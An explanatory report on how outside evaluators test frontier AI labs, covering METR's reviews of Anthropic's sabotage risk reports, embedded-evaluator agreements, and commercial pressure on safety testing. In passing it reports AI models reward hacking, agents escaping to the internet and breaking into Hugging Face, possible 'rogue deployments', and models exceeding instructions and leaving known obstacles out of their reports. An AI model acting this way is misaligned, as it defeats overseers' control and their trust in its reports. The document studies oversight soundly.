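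In SHADE-Arena, the test of secret sabotage, Anthropic used each company's own tool format, but its setup discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. The Claude models succeeded much more often than the other companies' models, and Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how well each model could work in that setup.

The exercise could not have stopped a bad release because all the models were already on the market. A rival would be an awkward choice for pre-release testing because it would see an unannounced product.

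Neither company appears to have published a second round. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and each side knows the other's models less well than its own. It preferred to publish its tests so that anyone could run them. In April 2026, thezvi proposed in *GPT 5.5* that every lab should run every test that any lab runs. This would make results easier to compare without giving a competitor early access, although each lab would still be testing its own models.

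### Public trackers

Gray Swan's public Frontier Hazard Tracker compares models on 17 measures, including prompt injection and reward hacking (cheating to raise a score). One organisation can test all the models in the same way, which allows comparisons that separate system cards don't. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, already had a dashboard of its own evaluations in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro led it in general ability and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first for safety, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

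Gray Swan's first results varied widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had the best results on prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A buyer who looked at only one measure could misjudge how safe Google's models are.

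The large gaps are more reliable than the order at the top. Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios. Running each scenario once could produce only multiples of 4%, so Gray Swan must have repeated them to get 0.8%. Repetition makes the rate for those scenarios more precise but gives little information about others, and a different set of 25 could easily reverse the order of Astra and Opus 5.5.

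Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. It can afford to, having raised $40 million from investors in May 2026. But it makes its money by selling testing and security products, and the AI labs are among its customers. It advertises this connection in the title of its own announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). FinTech Global's *Gray Swan raises $40m to secure AI at the frontier* reports that the company planned at the time to deepen its relationships with leading labs, and that 11 recent system cards had cited it.

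Gray Swan has other ties to AI developers. Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and then became chair of its safety and security committee. Gray Swan also developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* counts those tests among the tracker's 17, while other reports describe them as a separate release.

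These connections do not prove that the results are biased. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection despite the joint work. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for reward hacking, but that could be because both companies test heavily for it. However, labs that use Gray Swan's tests during development may have trained their models to resist its particular kinds of attack, and those models would then look safer on the tracker than they are against other attacks. Publishing enough detail for others to repeat the tests would help settle this. Gray Swan also has a commercial reason to make AI seem dangerous, because it sells protection against those dangers.

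### Protection for independent researchers

Independent researchers can test what they like, but they may break a lab's terms of use by doing it. A researcher who tries to jailbreak a model looks much like a criminal to the monitoring system, and the lab may close the account or, in principle, sue. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked companies to make two promises:

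- **A legal safe harbour:** the company will not take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting vulnerabilities.
- **A technical safe harbour:** the company will not suspend their accounts for the research. To make this workable, it could let trusted bodies such as universities vet the researchers, or offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. This is less of a problem for the legal promise, which would protect only people who follow the reporting rules, than for the technical one, because the company may have to decide whether to block an account before it receives any report. Having a university vet researchers would help with that decision. It would also stop the company from choosing its own testers, which OpenAI did for its biology bounty.

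Longpre and colleagues' later paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), added proposals for a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for sending reports to every company that might be affected. Such a system could be valuable for jailbreaks, since an attack on one lab's model often works on another's. Even with all these proposals in place, researchers would still need a lab's permission to go beyond the public product and study an unreleased model or read internal monitoring records.

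## What may evaluators working inside a lab see and publish?

Most outside testers learn about a model by sending it prompts. They can't read the lab's incident records, see how its staff use an unreleased model or ask an engineer why a test gave a strange result. An embedded evaluator can do some of these things because it has access to the lab's internal systems, documents or staff. The lab decides what the evaluator may look at, and it usually keeps the right to redact confidential passages from the evaluator's report before publication.

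### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, the nonprofit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, started by checking a lab's written argument against confidential evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might quietly do poor work on safety research or tamper with its successors' training data. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

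For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the full text of its report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold. METR sent a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, then followed up in writing and in interviews with key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, whether training could have made the model's written reasoning less trustworthy, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

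METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which is too simple to need writing down and which Anthropic's tests would miss. METR thought this unlikely. The exchange also improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version raised 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

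METR also assessed how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were true, whether it had balanced secrecy and openness reasonably, and whether any redaction affected METR's own conclusions. The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one in the text. They covered details, such as how Anthropic filters training data, that could help competitors or people who want to misuse a model.

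METR relied on some of the redacted information in agreeing that the report's reasoning also covered Opus 4.1. This information included an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The public version discloses that METR received this information but doesn't include it, so readers have to trust METR's judgement that the reasoning covers Opus 4.1. METR thought withholding the information was appropriate.

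The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR the five passages it had redacted and answered more than two dozen questions. METR accepted all five redactions but corrected some of the reasons given for them. One passage that Anthropic had withheld as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and METR thought Anthropic could have published part of another with little downside.

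METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, with more reservations than before. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, partly because the model might recognise those tests. It also doubted that Anthropic's small staff survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks without a major incident, evidence that a reviewer deciding before the launch would not have had.

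Anthropic told METR in private correspondence that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, the test of secret sabotage, had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included such information in the report. A check on redactions does not cover facts that a company left out of the report from the start.

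METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, one from 11 February and one it received on 3 March. When METR published its reviews on 12 March, the public could not yet read the newer version, but METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match it (METR, 2026).

In May 2026 METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about its February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. METR thought that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, Anthropic's framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. METR also noted that the report made no claims about Claude Mythos Preview, which was Anthropic's most capable model by the time the review was published.

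That verdict is good evidence that METR can criticise a company it depends on for access. It didn't end the relationship, as METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, according to METR's *Updates*.

### One report on four companies

When evaluators review a lab's own report, the lab chooses the argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR instead made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared unpublished information, such as how they used those models.

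In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents at four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing. The conclusion covers the same month at all four companies, from 16 February to 16 March. METR did not claim to have found such a group, but its conclusion is more worrying than the verdicts on Anthropic's sabotage reports.

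METR also stated that the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Such a statement is useful because readers can't tell from a redaction whether it hides a detail or the main evidence.

### Two visits to OpenAI

OpenAI set stricter terms for a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test its internal monitoring system. The researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and the devices they used never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary,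 and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

The evaluators found weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. This arrangement is reasonable for improving security but informs the public poorly, because a reader of the summary can't know whether anything is missing from it.

Time was the main constraint in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each of the agents' 70,000 messages and files. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have significantly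 worse judgement than human researchers.

### The programmes of autumn 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The terms were difficult to agree. Reuters reported in October that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

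Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. It is developing three tiers of access:

- **Narrow reviews.** The evaluator investigates a specific question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- **Wider information.** The evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluator can challenge them in public.
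- **Employee-like access.** The evaluator works with much the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams and has similar publication rights to the middle tier. Only METR is in this tier.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has provisionally agreed with OpenAI on another assessment of monitoring. Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training.

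| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff | Six from Apollo, for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A defined task for each assessor |
| Systems | Company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of the risk assessment teams | Resources chosen for each task, such as saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring records |
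| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material outside the agreed task. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo and Transluce can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
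| Publication | METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Disputed redactions | Anthropic can redact only narrowly defined categories, and METR can object in public | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| What employees say | No special rule announced | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |

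The rule on employees' statements would matter most if an employee told Apollo something embarrassing to OpenAI, such as that a monitoring system had been off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's records or if OpenAI issued an "attestation", a formal confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the employee had said.

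Some rule of this kind makes sense because employees can be wrong and their casual remarks aren't findings. Requiring independent proof would solve that problem, since Apollo would then publish only what it had checked. Apollo can also publish a statement it can't prove if OpenAI attests to it, but OpenAI decides whether to do so.

Apollo has some protection against abuse of these terms. OpenAI may not withhold data or redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may list the questions it could not assess. Apollo can also suggest employees to interview, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But OpenAI can redact the evidence behind a conclusion and leave the conclusion in place, so a reader might learn that Apollo found a serious problem without being able to judge how good the evidence was.

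### Did OpenAI match Anthropic?

Altman pledged "employee-like access" in September, but OpenAI's programme falls short of that. Employees don't normally need a defined task before they can look at a system, or permission to talk to each colleague. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

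Von Arx's complaint about Slack is a good one, because formal documents record what a company decided, while messages between colleagues are more likely to show who objected and what they worried about. Interviews serve the same purpose. She said employees help evaluators find their "blind spots".

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

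OpenAI had models to follow, even though the industry has not agreed on a standard. Anthropic had announced its terms a month earlier, a day after METR published a proposal. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic.) The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped found, had also described several purposes for third-party assessment, including checking whether the developer did its own tests properly and testing the same safety claim with different methods. The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI might start cautiously, but not why Altman promised employee-like access.

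A narrow task has advantages. An evaluator with access to everything and no particular question could spend months reading without reaching a conclusion. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not attempted this during internal use. Because the public knows these claims in advance, either side will find it hard to switch to different ones if the findings are unwelcome. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run it is studying.

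Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and expected their investigations to be valuable, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI did not mention that pledge. It presented the programme as support for its promises under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible. The Accord doesn't require employee-like access, so OpenAI could keep those promises and still break Altman's pledge.

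Anthropic has met more of its own pledge, but with only one evaluator and on a small scale. According to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people reading as much material as employees do would spend most of their capacity just keeping up. He would watch whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped the arrangement would become standard.

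### Can a chosen evaluator be independent?

Both labs chose their evaluators, so a critical one could be dropped. Anthropic's choice of METR is reassuring in this respect, because METR had rejected the argument in one of Anthropic's risk reports five months earlier. But Anthropic could choose a different evaluator next time.

According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires evaluators to be competent and independent, so they cannot own its shares or receive its funding. They can still have other commercial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic is working on model evaluations with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. It has also announced a partnership with Accenture and Amazon's cloud business to build AI products for large companies. Accenture therefore has an interest in Anthropic's commercial success, even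 if Anthropic pays Faculty nothing for its evaluations, and a harsh report could make Claude harder to sell to Accenture's clients.

Goodfire's position at OpenAI is similar. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down, which counts in favour of its independence. But as Mowshowitz noted, helping OpenAI's staff to debug training runs is closer to contract work than to an audit. The help may well make the models safer, though it is weak evidence that an outsider has checked OpenAI's claims.

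METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need a lab's money. Smaller evaluators may find it harder to refuse payment. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was "as always" money and that evaluators needed a viable business model (the story also appeared in Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

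Trade secrets can also be evidence of risk. The computing estimate for Opus 4 was commercially sensitive, but it also helped METR decide how much the model could have improved. Model architecture, which Anthropic keeps from METR, could cause a similar problem. Monitoring depends heavily on reading a model's reasoning as text, and some safety researchers fear that future models will do more of their reasoning internally, in a form people can't read. Whether a new model works this way would be both a valuable secret and one of the most important facts about its safety. METR might detect the change from the model's behaviour, but looking at the design would be more reliable.

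The right to dispute redactions helps with this problem because METR can tell the public that Anthropic has removed something important without revealing what it was. Readers still don't get the evidence, but an excessive cut hurts the company's reputation. This gives an evaluator more influence than it had in OpenAI's summer pilot, where it could not disclose that a redaction existed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

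In early October, between Altman's pledge and the announcement of the four assessors, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean he was accused of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

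OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three fired safety researchers had written about. They said the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI declined to discuss individual cases and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

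The public evidence can't settle who is right. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding details, and a serious leak would justify dismissal whatever the employee's opinions. But it has asked people to accept its conclusion without showing them any of the evidence. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a researcher whose job is to help an investigator might in good faith share something the company considers confidential, particularly if the rules are unclear.

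In an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three urged the company to set clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess what is allowed. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observed that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it, and suggested that good, clear rules would be an early test.

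Apollo's terms set some rules, but they are likely to discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from. An employee who isn't on the approved list can't raise a safety concern with Apollo unless OpenAI is told first. After the dismissals, few people may want to try. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has a grievance against the company, but the published terms support his point about access.

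### What evaluators want, and what auditors already have

In its 14 October proposal, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

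Private interviews would deal with the problem at OpenAI most directly, because an employee could speak without a manager knowing. The employee could still be dismissed if the information could have come from only one person. An evaluator would therefore have to find other evidence before publishing, or agree with the employee on what it could safely reveal.

Reports by different evaluators are also hard to compare, because "an outside review found the risk low" could describe two days of reading or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish such reviews. The lowest covers time-limited audits of particular systems, and the highest requires continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A company could then state the level of its audit, much as it states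 the level of a model's cybersecurity risk.

Apollo's four-month assessment of agreed claims looks closer to the bottom of that scale. METR's arrangement with Anthropic goes further because it covers the company's practices more broadly, but six people using systems that Anthropic provides would struggle to detect a determined deception. METR's earlier reviews had the same weakness because they relied mainly on documents and answers from Anthropic. There is no sign that Anthropic misled METR, and the company volunteered the fault in its SHADE-Arena experiments. The highest level is meant for companies that can't be relied on to disclose such problems themselves.

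Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Both kinds of outsider work inside the institution and see its confidential records. But a bank can't choose its examiners or declare part of its business off limits, and the examiners' agency can order it to change. METR has no comparable authority over Anthropic. It is freer to inform the public than bank examiners, who usually keep their findings confidential.

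Financial audit is a closer comparison on payment, because companies pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues examine the risks of copying this arrangement in AI. In the United States, several rules reduce those risks for listed companies. A public body oversees and inspects the auditors, investors can sue over a false audit, and the law bars auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. AI evaluators have no equivalent rules, so each lab decides whether a business partner such as Accenture is independent enough.

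## How does commercial pressure affect testing and disclosure?

Frontier labs decide how much time and money to spend on safety while competing for the same customers. Every week of testing delays a product that a rival may launch first. Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 share prospectus that its safety precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

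### Why two labs might both cut testing

An invented example shows how competition could lead two labs to test less than either would like. Lab A and Lab B are about to launch similar models, and each can test fully or cut testing short. The numbers stand for everything a lab gains from its launch, including sales, investment and reputation.

| | Lab B tests fully | Lab B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
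| **Lab A tests fully** | A gains 8, B gains 8 | A gains 4, B gains 10 |
| **Lab A cuts testing** | A gains 10, B gains 4 | A gains 5, B gains 5 |

Suppose labs A and B each choose between testing a model fully and cutting tests to launch earlier. If B tests fully, A gains 8 by testing fully and 10 by cutting tests, because an earlier launch wins some of B's customers. If B cuts tests, A gains 4 by testing fully and 5 by cutting them. A therefore does better by cutting tests, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both labs cut tests and each gains 5, although each would have gained 8 if both had tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if everyone at both labs cares about safety.

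Customers who value safety could change the result by leaving a lab that cuts its testing. Suppose this lowers the lab's payoff from cutting by 3, from 10 to 7 if the other lab tests fully and from 5 to 2 if it doesn't. Full testing brings 8 and 4 in those cases, so it is better in both. A loss of 1.5 would not be enough. Cutting would then bring 8.5 if the other lab tests fully, which is still more than 8, but 3.5 if it doesn't, which is less than 4. One lab would probably cut while the other tested fully.

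Customers can favor labs that test thoroughly only if they know which labs cut their testing, and system cards often omit how many hours and attempts went into it. Anthropic seems unsure how much customers will pay for safety. It wrote in its draft prospectus that "the market will reward" trustworthy AI, but that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*.

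Liability could have the same effect. If cutting tests adds a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the lab 30, the expected cost is again 3. The threat deters a lab only if it expects a court to make it pay. A shared rule requiring full testing would remove the option to cut and leave each lab with 8, so each has a selfish reason to want the rule as long as it also binds the other.

Another reason to want a rule is that one lab's accident can hurt the others. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

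The labs also launch several models a year, so they can respond to each other. If lab A cuts its testing once, it gains an extra 2. If lab B then cuts its own testing in return, A gets 5 instead of 8 from the next launch, a loss of 3 that outweighs the gain. This threat should make both labs more careful, but only if each can tell when the other has cut its testing, and most testing happens in private.

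### Signs that labs test less

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Financial Times, which relied on eight people familiar with the matter, also described the tests as less thorough and less well resourced, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

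When a reporter asked about the story, OpenAI pointed to its recently updated Preparedness Framework but didn't address the figures. Eight sources are hard to dismiss, though testers usually want more time than they get.

The number of days spent testing is also a rough measure of effort, because labs now automate much of the work. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, more searching than any team could have done by hand in six months. In 2025, some OpenAI researchers complained that the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. Later that year, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biology safeguards, so either the complaint was too strong or the company responded to it.

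Only scattered figures exist for 2026. SecureBio got GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before launch, and the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI announced on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and began releasing it 27 days later. These periods are much shorter than GPT-4's six months, but they don't show whether testing has become shorter or longer since the Financial Times report, because the labs don't routinely publish when they start and finish testing a model.

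Former staff have described the pressure too. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic early in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and left in September. The State of AI reports that he told a newspaper the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. His account is useful because it doesn't accuse his colleagues of bad faith, which the invented example doesn't require either. But he worked there for less than a year, and the published remark doesn't identify a test that Anthropic shortened or dropped.

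Rival launches often come close together. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reported that GPT-6 Astra came out days after Claude Fable 5.1, and that both companies claimed to lead the field. The timing is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than it seems, because Anthropic launched models on 1 and 22 September, and any date between them was within ten days of an Anthropic launch. Even a hurried launch doesn't prove that the lab skipped a test.

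Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026, according to OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic's S-1*. That is more than $13.5 billion in three months. Delaying a new model by a month would cost Anthropic much less than a third of that sum, because many customers would keep paying for the older model. The danger is that customers might switch to a competitor. The research institute Epoch AI, cited by Yeni Şafak, estimates that even free models trail the best paid ones by only about four months. A one-month delay would use up about a quarter of that lead.

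### Claude Mythos Preview

The labs have also held models back. In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. It feared that the model would give attackers previously unknown ways into every major operating system and browser. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, this was the first model that a lab had initially withheld from the public altogether since OpenAI's GPT-2, an early text generator that turned out to be harmless.

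Anthropic gave up revenue from public sales when it restricted the model, but it hasn't published an estimate of the amount. Its total revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, when the restriction began, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

Anthropic may have had other motives. A model too dangerous to sell is good advertising, and Project Glasswing let large technology companies try it. Anthropic could also have faced lawsuits if criminals had used Mythos to attack hospitals or banks. The blogger admits he took Anthropic's word for the danger, but he thought a false claim would have backfired quickly, because Anthropic had published examples of the flaws and the companies in the programme could check for themselves.

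The restriction was still useful, whatever the motives. For at least a few weeks, defenders could look for flaws with a tool that most attackers didn't have. In June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with extra filters. It had delayed public access to its strongest line of models until it could sell them more safely, which is roughly what its safety policy was meant to achieve.

### The pauses in training

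OpenAI said on 7 August that it would slow development of GPT-6 Astra until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a frontier lab has committed to slowing its own model over cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's caution to the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra.

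OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks but continued smaller training runs and evaluations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later reported that it had kept larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer and had restarted the biggest on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

A second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped the training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had AI agents attack its own training systems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found flaws in almost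 every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and has since trained its frontier models without live internet access.

Offline training may cost more than the pauses did, because it has no end date. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that cutting AI data centres off from the internet brings heavy overheads. But Anthropic is bearing this kind of cost too. It had begun limiting its own newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its change, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. The simple version of the invented example doesn't predict this, since either company could have gained by letting the other act alone.

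Self-interest explains much of OpenAI's behaviour. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, so another escape could have brought lawsuits and government action. Staff were also worried, and losing researchers to a rival would hurt the company. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios that researchers had found the problem "more long-term and widespread" than they first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Shipper doesn't work at OpenAI, so his account is second-hand.

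Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training after its own models broke into outside systems. Separately, it delayed the initial training of an advanced new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

A month is a long delay in this market, and Anthropic disclosed it while seeking money from investors. But protecting a model from theft also makes commercial sense, because a rival with a stolen copy could sell the same abilities without paying to develop them. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will wait for security than that it would delay a release because a safety test was inconclusive. Other work continued, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow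 down.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in September because of its behaviour in internal tests. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on the original date. OpenAI also paid to train a model it never sold, though it could reuse much of what it learned.

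The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra had a commercial side. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files won't want one that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so the model may have been a bad product as well as an unsafe one. Its release would also have come weeks after the second training pause, when another incident would have been especially damaging. The company could still have sold the model with a warning, but it chose not to.

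Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for GPT-6.1, two days before Anthropic joined the stock market. In its launch post, OpenAI claimed that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. But Astra tends to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have judged that the remaining problem was small enough, or it may have been less willing to skip a second release. It hasn't published results for GPT-6.1 that would let outsiders compare the two models.

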